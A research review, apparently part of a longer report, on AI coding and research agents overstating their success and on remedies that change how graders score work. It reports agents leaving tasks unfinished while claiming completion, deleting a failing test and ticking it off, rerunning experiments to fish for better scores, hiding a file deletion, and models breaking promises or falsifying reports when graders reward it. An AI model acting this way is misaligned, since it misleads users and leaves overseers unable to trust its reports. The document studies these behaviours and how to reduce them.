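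In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research described the problem in detail, mostly from experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Given a large task with a loose specification, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then reported that it had finished. Its final message often included a long, uninformative list of what it had done, sometimes with checkmarks, and played down or omitted what was missing. The model was most likely to skip tricky parts whose completion would not be immediately apparent.

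In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other things while it waits, and to make it interruptible at certain points. The model added asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. It did not make the program interruptible or test its work. The existing tests still passed because the code they ran had not changed. In its report, the model presented keeping the old functions as a deliberate "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

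Another agent ran a script to set up new machines. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent said only that the task was done. Greenblatt also found the models reluctant to test a program from start to finish, which might reveal a fault. They preferred narrow tests they could be confident of passing, and they almost never volunteered doubts about their own work.

Greenblatt calls the pattern apparent-success-seeking, a general tendency to make work look successful, possibly at the expense of other aims. The term does not imply a plan to deceive. Greenblatt thinks the behaviour comes mostly from a jumble of habits that did well in training.

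Greenblatt guesses that the cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade. If a grader notices an obvious failure but overlooks a missing part, a model can score higher by skipping the risky part and not mentioning it. The assistant that skipped the NumPy installation gained in the same way. Greenblatt had to infer the reward from the models' behaviour, whereas the researchers who saw rubric-trained models claim to meet every requirement knew what the reward was.

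The problem is probably more common in Greenblatt's use of the models, which often involves agents working unsupervised for long periods on very difficult tasks outside ordinary software engineering. People who work closely with a model on routine programming should see the problem less. The account also gives examples and impressions, with few counts. Some people told Greenblatt that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less but was less competent at loosely specified tasks.

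Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the problem would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to usefulness, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated. Both estimates assume tasks as demanding for future models as Greenblatt's were for Opus. Greenblatt thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on work that is very hard to check, where even experts often disagree.

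### Misleading reports in later models

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, written for the research organisation Transluce, Selena Zhang (2026) looked for this behaviour in 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained a severe misrepresentation of success. In one session, an agent had to update a set of tests and deleted one it could not get to pass. The agent mentioned the deletion in its private reasoning, but ticked off "Integration Tests Converted" in its summary to the user.

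*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Dongmei Zhang, 2026) examines cases in which an agent later admitted that its report had been wrong. Overstated success was the most common type. Resolving each problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and almost 13 minutes. The sample excludes false reports that nobody questioned, which a grader would be most likely to reward.

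A controlled test found much higher rates. Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve leading agents to review collections of files and checked which files they opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agents did not read all the files. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, they either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. This rate ranged from 59% to 96% across the twelve models. Overall, about 55% of runs ended in a misleading report.

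The difference between 2% and 55% is less surprising given that Transluce counted only severe cases in everyday sessions, while Tosato counted any undisclosed gap in reviews with many files to read. Reading each file is an example of invisible help, because a user who receives a list of defects cannot tell which files the agent opened. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

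The newest models seem to cheat less, at least in some tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the AI safety company Gray Swan, which ran each model five times through 25 scenarios that offered a way to game the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Freeing the space was visible help, while restraint would have meant leaving that file alone.

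A model that cheats less may still misreport its results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts. Fable 5.2 took the shortcuts about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But some of its write-ups gave numbers that differed from those in its code, and it seemed to overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5.

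The lower rate may also be partly because the model detected that it was being tested. In one environment, adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1. These results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice describes them as very tentative. Greenblatt's year ends in April 2027, and Greenblatt was less sure about overselling than about agents that stop early for no good reason.

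### Research results that looked better than they were

Scientific research involves long, unsupervised work, and its results take effort to check. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new method for the later stages of language-model training. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

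Fable 5's method did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training. Comparing results after similar training times reduced the figure to 15%.

Both models reported better results than these. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. If the scores of a useless method follow a bell curve, the best of ten independent runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true score. In their transcripts, both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their results. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing them "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some measurements, while Sol's did not mention them.

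The write-ups also described the new methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both. A reader would therefore get a false impression from mostly accurate sentences. Epoch could not tell how far the reruns reflected deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

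The reporting problem persisted in newer models. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably encountered the human method in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding it. It did not mention the method in its report, although it had searched for the method's name in the code it was given. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main innovation, although it contributed little to the score.

### Longer patches with useful additions

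Output that looks padded can still be useful. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful coding runs by 18 models. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who originally solved the problem. On SWE-bench Verified, which supplied most of the tasks, 61% of the extra edits were tests, 21% code, 13% documentation, and the rest comments or formatting.

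The comparison includes the agents' tests but not the developers', which accounts for some of the difference. Outside test files, the median model changed 1.09 times as many lines as the developers did.

To find out whether the code was necessary, Goel and colleagues split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. They undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If a test then failed, the block was needed. A patch's score is the share of its blocks that are needed:

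$$\text{NP} = \frac{\text{needed blocks}}{\text{all blocks}}.$$

In the paper's example, an agent fixes a function that crashes when given an empty date. Its patch contains the fix, an extra type check, a renamed variable and a logging statement. Of these four changes, only the fix makes a test fail when undone, so the patch scores 1/4. Code scored far higher in the real runs.

| Task set and standard for needed code | Agents | Developers |
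|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: a test fails without it | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified: as above, or it changes behaviour as the developer's patch does | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified: as above, or it changes behaviour in any way | 97.8% | 97.0% |
| DeepSWE (longer tasks): a test fails without it | 79.7% | 78.5% |

By the first standard, 11 of the 18 models left less unneeded code than developers did, and only three Gemini Flash models left significantly more. Because tests do not cover everything a patch is meant to do, a language model wrote extra inputs for most of the blocks that had seemed unneeded. These inputs compared three versions of the program: the agent's full patch, the patch without the block, and the developer's patch. If the full patch behaved like the developer's and the patch without the block did not, the block was counted as needed.

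This second check raised both scores, but the agents went from 2.3 points ahead to 4.5 points behind. It cleared about 35% of the agents' doubtful blocks. Another 45% changed the program in ways that the developer had not.

The second check favours developers, however, because it uses their own patches as the standard. Any developer block that affects behaviour meets that standard automatically, while agents get credit only if they make the same choice. Counting every change in behaviour as needed removes that advantage, and the agents then score slightly higher than developers. But this count is too generous, since a change nobody asked for may do harm.

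None of these standards handles invisible help well. The company's tests pass without the quiet assistant's time-zone repair, so the repair would count as unneeded under the first standard. It would also be unneeded under the second if the developer had fixed only the date format. The agents' "unneeded" code could therefore include both silent repairs and meddling. Goel and colleagues have not yet had human reviewers distinguish the two.

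On the longer tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark, code made up 58% of the extra edits and tests only 26%. The agents' code was about as necessary as the developers', but models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code (rank correlation −0.59). This relationship did not appear on SWE-bench Verified.

Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched programs, and the tests that the agents had added caught 68.1% of them. Existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%, and the benchmark's own tests caught 77.1%. The agents' tests also caught 22.7% of the bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. Adding many tests might impress a grader, but the tests can also protect the program from later mistakes.

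The researchers also tried to remove unneeded code automatically, without using the benchmark's hidden tests. One method asked each model to justify every part of its patch and dropped whatever the model could not justify. Another undid each block of the patch and left it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed.

| Method | Unneeded blocks found | Removed blocks that were unneeded | Patches that still worked |
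|---|---|---|---|
| Model justifies its changes | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with available tests | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |

The methods covered different sets of patches, and only 2,495 patches could be pruned. More than half of the blocks that pruning removed were needed. Most of these needed blocks implemented behaviour that no available test checked, so a pruner of this kind would also delete the time-zone repair.

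The study does not refute Greenblatt's complaint, which is mainly about unfinished work, because it includes only patches that passed their tests. It also examined the code without checking the agents' reports about it. Passing the tests also does not make a patch acceptable, since maintainers in METR's study rejected roughly half of such patches. But the results do show that a longer patch is not evidence of showy work.

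### Two chat models tuned for approval

OpenAI, which knew what rewards it had used, has explained the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It still considers the signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

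Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. A trial based on users' immediate reactions was poorly suited to catching a fault that came partly from training on such reactions. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it would begin to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

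This case is good evidence that immediate approval can help push a released model in the wrong direction. It does not isolate the effect of the clicks, because OpenAI published no comparison without them. The fault was mainly agreement and flattery, so the case offers little evidence about explanations or hidden repairs.

Meta's Llama 4 is closer to a case of visible help. In April 2025, Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of its Llama 4 Maverick model had scored 1417 in LMArena's ranking, but it released a different version to the public. In response, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. The Decoder reports that the model consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons in these comparisons.

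Meta described the experimental version of Llama 4 on LMArena as "optimized for conversationality" and said that it often tries out different variants. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The public version was more concise, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. AiNews reported that when LMArena ranked the public version, several older models beat it, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

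Meta tuned one of two variants of the same model more heavily for chat, and that variant displayed more visible help and ranked higher. This supports the third link, that optimising for approval shifts a model towards visible help, although Meta made the change deliberately and did not publish its method. Nobody measured whether the tuned variant was less accurate or less careful, so the case offers no evidence on the fourth link, that invisible help falls as a result.

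### Ability, imitation, instructions and context limits

Misleading reports may have causes other than feedback training. A model may fail to notice that its work is incomplete or wrong. Greenblatt thinks this explains part of the problem, for example when a model quietly relaxes a difficult requirement it has not understood. Limited ability also explains why Epoch's models did not invent a method as good as the human one.

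Lack of ability is a poorer explanation of what Epoch and Tosato reported. Both of Epoch's models had recognised that their reruns would inflate the results, and Tosato's agents are well able to open a file. Greenblatt found that a model typically admits to unfinished work as soon as someone asks. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model already knew, because the question may prompt it to check for the first time. Greenblatt also noticed that asking a model to look for problems can lead it to assume there must be one.

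Models might also have learned the habit from human writing. Research papers tend to stress what is new, and programmers' summaries tend to list what they finished. A model that had only learned to imitate such text could oversell its work without any reward for doing so. Comparing the same model before and after feedback training would help test this. Naboulsi found that fabricated citations were far more common after post-training, which suggests that imitation of the original training text is not the full explanation. But post-training includes imitation of chosen answers as well as preference training, and nobody has made the same comparison for the agents' work reports.

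Instructions clearly matter in some cases. Epoch told its models to beat a baseline, which gave them a reason to search for a high score. An agent's built-in instructions may include writing tests or summarising its changes, and Goel and colleagues' main results come from a single agent program, GitHub Copilot CLI. But Opus 4.5 often stopped early even though Greenblatt explicitly told it to complete its tasks thoroughly. None of these studies describes an instruction to give a false report.

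Limits on how much text a model can take in at once explain some of the unfinished work. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before its limit of 200,000 tokens. Opus 4.6 has a limit of a million tokens and tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000. Greenblatt suggests that training may have taught models to finish early, perhaps through a penalty on length or because runs that exceeded the limit failed.

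A model that runs out of context can still report what it left out. When Tosato required agents to delegate work to other agents, which should ease the context limit, they read more of the files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. Limited ability and limited context therefore explain incomplete work better than they explain the failure to disclose it, which graders would be likely to reward.

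### Do models aim at what the grader rewards?

OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research tested the grading explanation more directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can exploit a test through a narrow habit without considering the grader, and a model that aims to please its grader may behave well when the grader rewards good behaviour.

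The researchers changed a model's beliefs by training it on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. One set of documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while another authority prefers ordinary loops. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

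$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_{\text{grader likes comprehensions}} - \text{rate}_{\text{grader likes loops}},$$

where each rate is how often that copy uses comprehensions instead of loops. If the first copy uses them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. Using two copies matters because a single set of documents might increase the use of comprehensions just by mentioning them. Here both sets mention both styles, and only the preferences differ.

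Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of a model from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gaps stayed small and changed less. The growth in the grader gap is hard to explain by later versions being more capable and so absorbing the invented documents better, because that should have widened the other gaps too.

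To check the measurement, the researchers tested it on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit its rewards, and its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a second such model, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned reward exploitation less thoroughly.

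The same approach worked for honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete the task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or completion. This belief affected the early version much less. A second test, in which the model faced penalties unless it falsified reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

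This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can make a model follow its grader's preferences, because it compares versions from the same training run. It fits Greenblatt's explanation but doesn't confirm it. The researchers studied unreleased versions of o3, while Greenblatt observed Claude models, and a model that follows its grader will oversell its work only if it has learned that graders reward overselling. The researchers also gave the models their beliefs about graders instead of finding out which ones ordinary training had produced. The same method could directly test the preference for visible help by teaching one copy of a model that graders reward a list of ticked items and another that they reward a plain statement of what remains undone.

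## Trials of remedies that change what is scored

If graders give too much credit for visible helpfulness, developers can try to correct the scores. They can penalize length, retrain the reward model, fix the rubric, or reward qualities that graders tend to overlook. Researchers have usually judged these corrections by whether they reduce the targeted bias, and have rarely checked what else changes in the trained model.

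### A charge for every token

The simplest correction leaves the reward model alone and subtracts a charge for each token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used the reward

$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\lambda$ sets the size of the charge. At $\lambda = 8$, an answer that is 100 tokens longer than its rival has to score more than eight points higher to beat it.

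The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, with four runs at each of three penalty strengths. They then tested the models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, and 1,000 open questions from TriviaQA. With each TriviaQA answer, the model also gave a probability that the answer was right.

| Measure | Original model | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
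|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The strongest penalty shortened answers by a sixth, as intended, and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged. But the model also became overconfident and answered far fewer open questions correctly. A developer who checked only answer length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed both problems. Neither occurred when the model was trained without a penalty, so the penalty caused them.

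The model's overconfidence, the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, grew from 24 to 43 points, and lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 points. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty removes hedging because models hedge and elaborate when they are unsure, and reward models score hedged answers lower. This explains the rise in confidence better than the drop in accuracy.

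The researchers did not test whether the policy came to rely more on stated confidence to earn reward, and they did not count refusals. Accuracy on open questions varied widely at the strongest penalty, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%. The experiment covers one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it shows that this kind of damage can happen but not how common it is.

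### How one bias replaces another

Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, meaning that removing one bias from a reward shifts the training pressure onto another. A simplified version of the paper's mathematics shows that this can happen even if the correction does not change the reward for the second feature.

Suppose a reward model gives $c_{\text{len}}$ points per unit of length and $c_{\text{conf}}$ points per unit of expressed confidence. In the starting model's answers, both features follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. The exact solution to the RLHF objective then gives an average confidence of

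$$\frac{c_{\text{conf}} + \rho\, c_{\text{len}}}{\beta}.$$

Let $c_{\text{len}} = 1$, $c_{\text{conf}} = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$. If the starting model's longer answers tend to be more hedged, with $\rho = -0.4$, average confidence after training is 0.1. Removing the reward for length raises it to 0.5, because training no longer favours long answers, which tend to be hedged. If $\rho = 0$, the correction does not affect confidence. If $\rho = 0.4$, the correction lowers confidence from 0.9 to 0.5.

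The outcome therefore depends on $\rho$, which is a property of the model in training. A benchmark that scores a fixed set of answers never uses that model, so its results are the same in all three cases. Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger result. They construct four starting models for which the same correction has four different outcomes: a clean success, a success with a side effect, a substitution, and an overcorrection that makes the answers worse. Every score on the fixed answers is identical across the four, so even a benchmark with access to each answer's true value could not distinguish them.

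Benchmarks that check only how a reward model ranks answers also don't measure the scale of its scores. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but in training it has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty.

The proof shows that fixed tests can fail, but not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a fixed benchmark predicted the quality of the resulting policies fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.61 after PPO. However, those reward models differed in how many labelling errors their training data contained, not in which bias someone had tried to remove.

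There is some evidence that models penalised for length shift to other features instead. Lamparth and colleagues describe testing a similar length penalty on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Answer quality still declined late in training, and the models became too ready to refuse requests. The evidence for the refusals consists of examples, with no comparison to models trained without the penalty.

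A length penalty could also favour flattery. In 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

### Reward models that ignore length

Developers can also remove the preference for length from the reward model. Singhal and colleagues balanced the training comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, this changed the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The resulting policy won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary policy on Stack and 44% on RLCD.

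A different design gives the reward model two outputs. Training pushes one to track length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and only the second scores the policy. In the original tests, this improved policies at equal length. But a later study found that balancing the data and splitting the output each more than doubled the error rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

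Other corrections work on a finished reward model. Post-hoc calibration fits a curve of average score against length and subtracts it from the scores. A probe developed by Fein and colleagues finds the direction in the model's internal activity that separates long answers from short ones and removes that direction. Lamparth and colleagues tested both on five reward models, using each to pick the best of 64 answers to every prompt.

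Across all answers to general prompts, calibration cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model choosing the best answer compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. One reward model went from mildly favouring longer answers (0.09) to more strongly favouring shorter ones (−0.23). On school maths problems, calibration reduced the accuracy of another model's choices from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the accuracy of the other four changed by less than a point.

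The probe weakened the within-prompt correlation in all five models on general prompts. In a length-adjusted comparison, four of the models then chose better answers and the fifth chose worse ones. The result favours a method that Lamparth and Fein helped develop, and they ran the rival method at one fixed setting without tuning it for each model.

### Flipped training pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which the answer with a given feature is rejected, rather than removing the feature from the score. They took comparisons from the Skywork data where neither answer had a given bias, such as heavy jargon. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add the jargon, and the original winner remained the preferred answer in the new pair. The researchers then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

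Disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. Nearly all the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. For length, it fell by only 3.4 points. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did.

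The method may be only partly effective because the rewritten answer had already lost the original comparison. A reward model can rank the new pair correctly using the existing difference in quality, without learning anything about jargon. Pairing an answer with a version of itself padded with jargon would isolate the feature better.

Scores on the general benchmark RewardBench hardly changed, so the repair did not noticeably damage the reward models' overall judgement. But RewardBench also uses fixed answers, and Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy, so their results cannot rule out bias substitution.

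### Checking the trained model

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and found none with enough evidence to establish that it had removed a bias without shifting or overcorrecting it. In five, answer quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the new tests of calibration and the probe. Twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out a side effect. The remaining thirteen did not measure or isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality. The missing evidence does not show that the corrections failed, and some of the twelve may have worked without side effects.

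The paper advises developers to train a policy on the corrected reward, or at least use that reward to select answers. They should then measure the quality of the policy's own outputs and several features that the correction did not target, including length, confidence and sycophancy. They should repeat the test with at least two unrelated starting models, since the same correction can help one and harm another. The judge of quality should not use the same criteria as the reward.

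Even this procedure shows only that no measured feature became worse. Length and confidence are easy to include because they appear in every answer, but someone would have to work out how to count restraint or unrequested repairs before adding them.

### Repairing the rubric

Rubrics seem easier to fix than reward models because people can read and edit them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the failures of medical rubrics mainly to adding up separate criteria, and proposes protocol-level rubrics as a fix. A language model sorts the criteria in each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. In medicine, the stages are ruling out dangerous conditions, investigating, and deciding what the patient should do next.

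A group of criteria earns credit only if the answer meets all of them, so isolated fragments earn little. In a group of three, for example, if the model meets two of the criteria half the time each, independently, meeting the third earns the group's credit only a quarter of the time. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit whatever else the answer contains.

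With the failure clauses, some kinds of restraint affect the score. Adding a needless high-risk test to an answer lowered the repaired reward by 5.8 points but hardly changed the ordinary reward. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the repaired reward by 2.2 points and the ordinary reward by 0.9.

After training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 36.8 for appropriateness, compared with 26.0 under the ordinary sum, and covered slightly more of the rubrics. In the fever example, its answer was half as long and met both physician criteria. But the untrained model had scored 54.1 for appropriateness, so the repair recovered well under half of the loss. The repair still adds the groups' credits together, so extra material in one group can make up for failure in another. Answers averaged 9,800 characters, about three times the length of the untrained model's.

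The simpler method of imitating the example answers supplied with the training data, without reinforcement learning, did better on these two measures, raising appropriateness to 66.3 and giving similar coverage. But it lowered the score on medical exam questions by 5.7 points, while training on the repaired rubrics left that score almost unchanged.

*Rubric Dropout* leaves the criteria as they are but hides a random share $f$ of them at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. This is meant to make shortcuts less reliable, since a stock summary added to satisfy "well organised" gains no points for it when that criterion is hidden.

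If criteria drop out independently, an answer's lead over the average answer to the same prompt shrinks by the factor $1-f$ on average, and the variance of that lead is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2,$$

where $w_k$ is a criterion's weight and $\delta_k$ is the answer's lead on it. Suppose one answer leads by three points on a single criterion and another leads by one point on each of three criteria. With half the criteria hidden, both lead by 1.5 points on average, but the standard deviation is 1.5 for the first and about 0.9 for the second. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from broad improvements than from a single trick. The paper offers this as an intuition rather than a demonstrated mechanism.

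In tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, hiding about half the criteria raised a stronger judge's late-training score from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. Hiding criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 under ordinary training. In medicine, peak scores were about the same with or without hidden criteria, so a developer who could use the stronger judge might do as well by stopping ordinary training early. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered the late-training medical score to 27.0.

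Dropout cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find missing criteria before training begins. An attacking model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric until the bad answer loses credit, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria remain. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the original rubric gives full marks to an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the revised rubric catches the error.

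Rubrics repaired this way picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step and 74.0% for the best rival method. The number of criteria barely changed. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out the bad answer.

Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on the repaired rubrics and got the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, although some margins were tiny. The advantage remained after adjustment for length and style. They treat this as indirect evidence of less reward hacking, which they did not measure.

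The attacker searches for bad answers that score well, so its search does not target good work that earns no credit. For the date bug, it might submit a reply that rewrites working code, and the revised rubric could then stop favouring such rewrites over replies that leave the code alone. It might also submit a fix that leaves the time-zone fault in place, but only if it detected the fault and the judge could confirm it.

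### Rewarding caution and honesty by name

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tried also rewarding models for qualities that ordinary rewards may miss. They defined fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong, and generated conversations in twelve fields to test for them. The robot-fleet rubric from this set rewards the lowest-risk workable path over a broad cosmetic rollout.

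The new conversations replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 evaluations of alignment, safety and health advice. Across all 53, its scores were an average of 9.1 percentage points better. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

To test whether the reward or the conversations produced the gains, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction-following. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. This is good evidence that the traits need to be rewarded specifically.

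In one example, a user who is stopping a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, asks only for calming films. The ordinary model lists films, while the model trained on the traits warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, recommends medical supervision and then suggests films. A grader who checks only whether the user got films might treat the warning as clutter, since its benefit would come later.

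The training mostly rewards what a reply says. A model could satisfy the criteria for the robot fleet by recommending a small trial and stating the remaining risk, without having to refrain from making a real update. Some results suggest that the model learned more than cautious language. When the new data was limited to health, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks still rose from 0.14 to 0.40. But these evaluations mainly test for misconduct and poor advice, so they offer little evidence about useful work that nobody requested or noticed.

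### Benefits missing from the record

All these corrections change how the grader scores the record of the work, so none of them can reward a benefit that the record does not show. Suppose the quiet assistant's reply about the date bug has 20 tokens and the explaining assistant's has 300. A length penalty with $\lambda = 4$ would favour the quiet assistant by 11.2 points, but it would give the same advantage to an assistant that wrote the same short reply without fixing the time-zone fault. Calibration and flipped pairs might also reduce the credit for four paragraphs on date formats, but they would not distinguish the assistant that fixed the fault from the one that did not.

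A criterion such as "repairs related faults" also would not help a grader who sees only the reply, because the reply never mentions the time-zone repair.

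## Trials of remedies that show the grader more

Developers can train on graders' ratings in a way that accounts for what the graders could not see, or they can give graders better evidence. Researchers have trained models with some of these remedies, but have tested others only by measuring how well graders perform with them.

### Learning from ratings with the rater's view in mind

Ordinary RLHF assumes that a rating reflects what the assistant actually did. Lang and colleagues also studied a version that assumes it reflects what the rater believed the assistant did. Suppose a developer knows that a rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant installed NumPy. If skipping the installation is worth 0 and the rater gives the empty log a 2.5, the developer can infer that a silent installation is worth 5.

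In general, let the vector $G$ hold the true return of every possible sequence of events. Each row of the matrix $B$ holds the probabilities that the rater assigns to those sequences after seeing a particular log, so the rater's scores are $BG$. Theorem 5.2 states that even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of $B$, the ratings fit every return function of the form

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \quad \text{where } BG' = 0.$$

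The constant $c$ does not change which policy is best. $G'$ is a change in the returns that cancels out when the rater averages over what might have happened. Some assignment of rewards to individual states must also produce that change. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such changes the ambiguity.

The CUDA example has this problem because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the ratings depend only on an average of the two cases. The true value of each is 11, but if the rater thinks they are equally likely, values of 1 without suppression and 21 with it would produce the same ratings. A learner that inferred those values would teach the assistant to suppress errors. The NumPy example has no ambiguity, and the ratings determine the returns up to a constant.

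Lang and colleagues tested this method on the four toy cases in which ordinary RLHF had learned the wrong action, and it found the best action in three. In both NumPy cases, the assistant learned to install silently, even though the sceptical rater undervalued that choice by an average of 2.25 points. In the CUDA case with a 10% chance of success, it learned to stop after the drivers, which the rater undervalued by 5.4 points. The method therefore rewarded quiet work and restraint that the rater still could not see. In the other CUDA case, the assistant still hid errors, because the ratings were also consistent with a reward for hiding them. The theory predicted ambiguity in the successful CUDA case too, and the paper attributes that success to luck.

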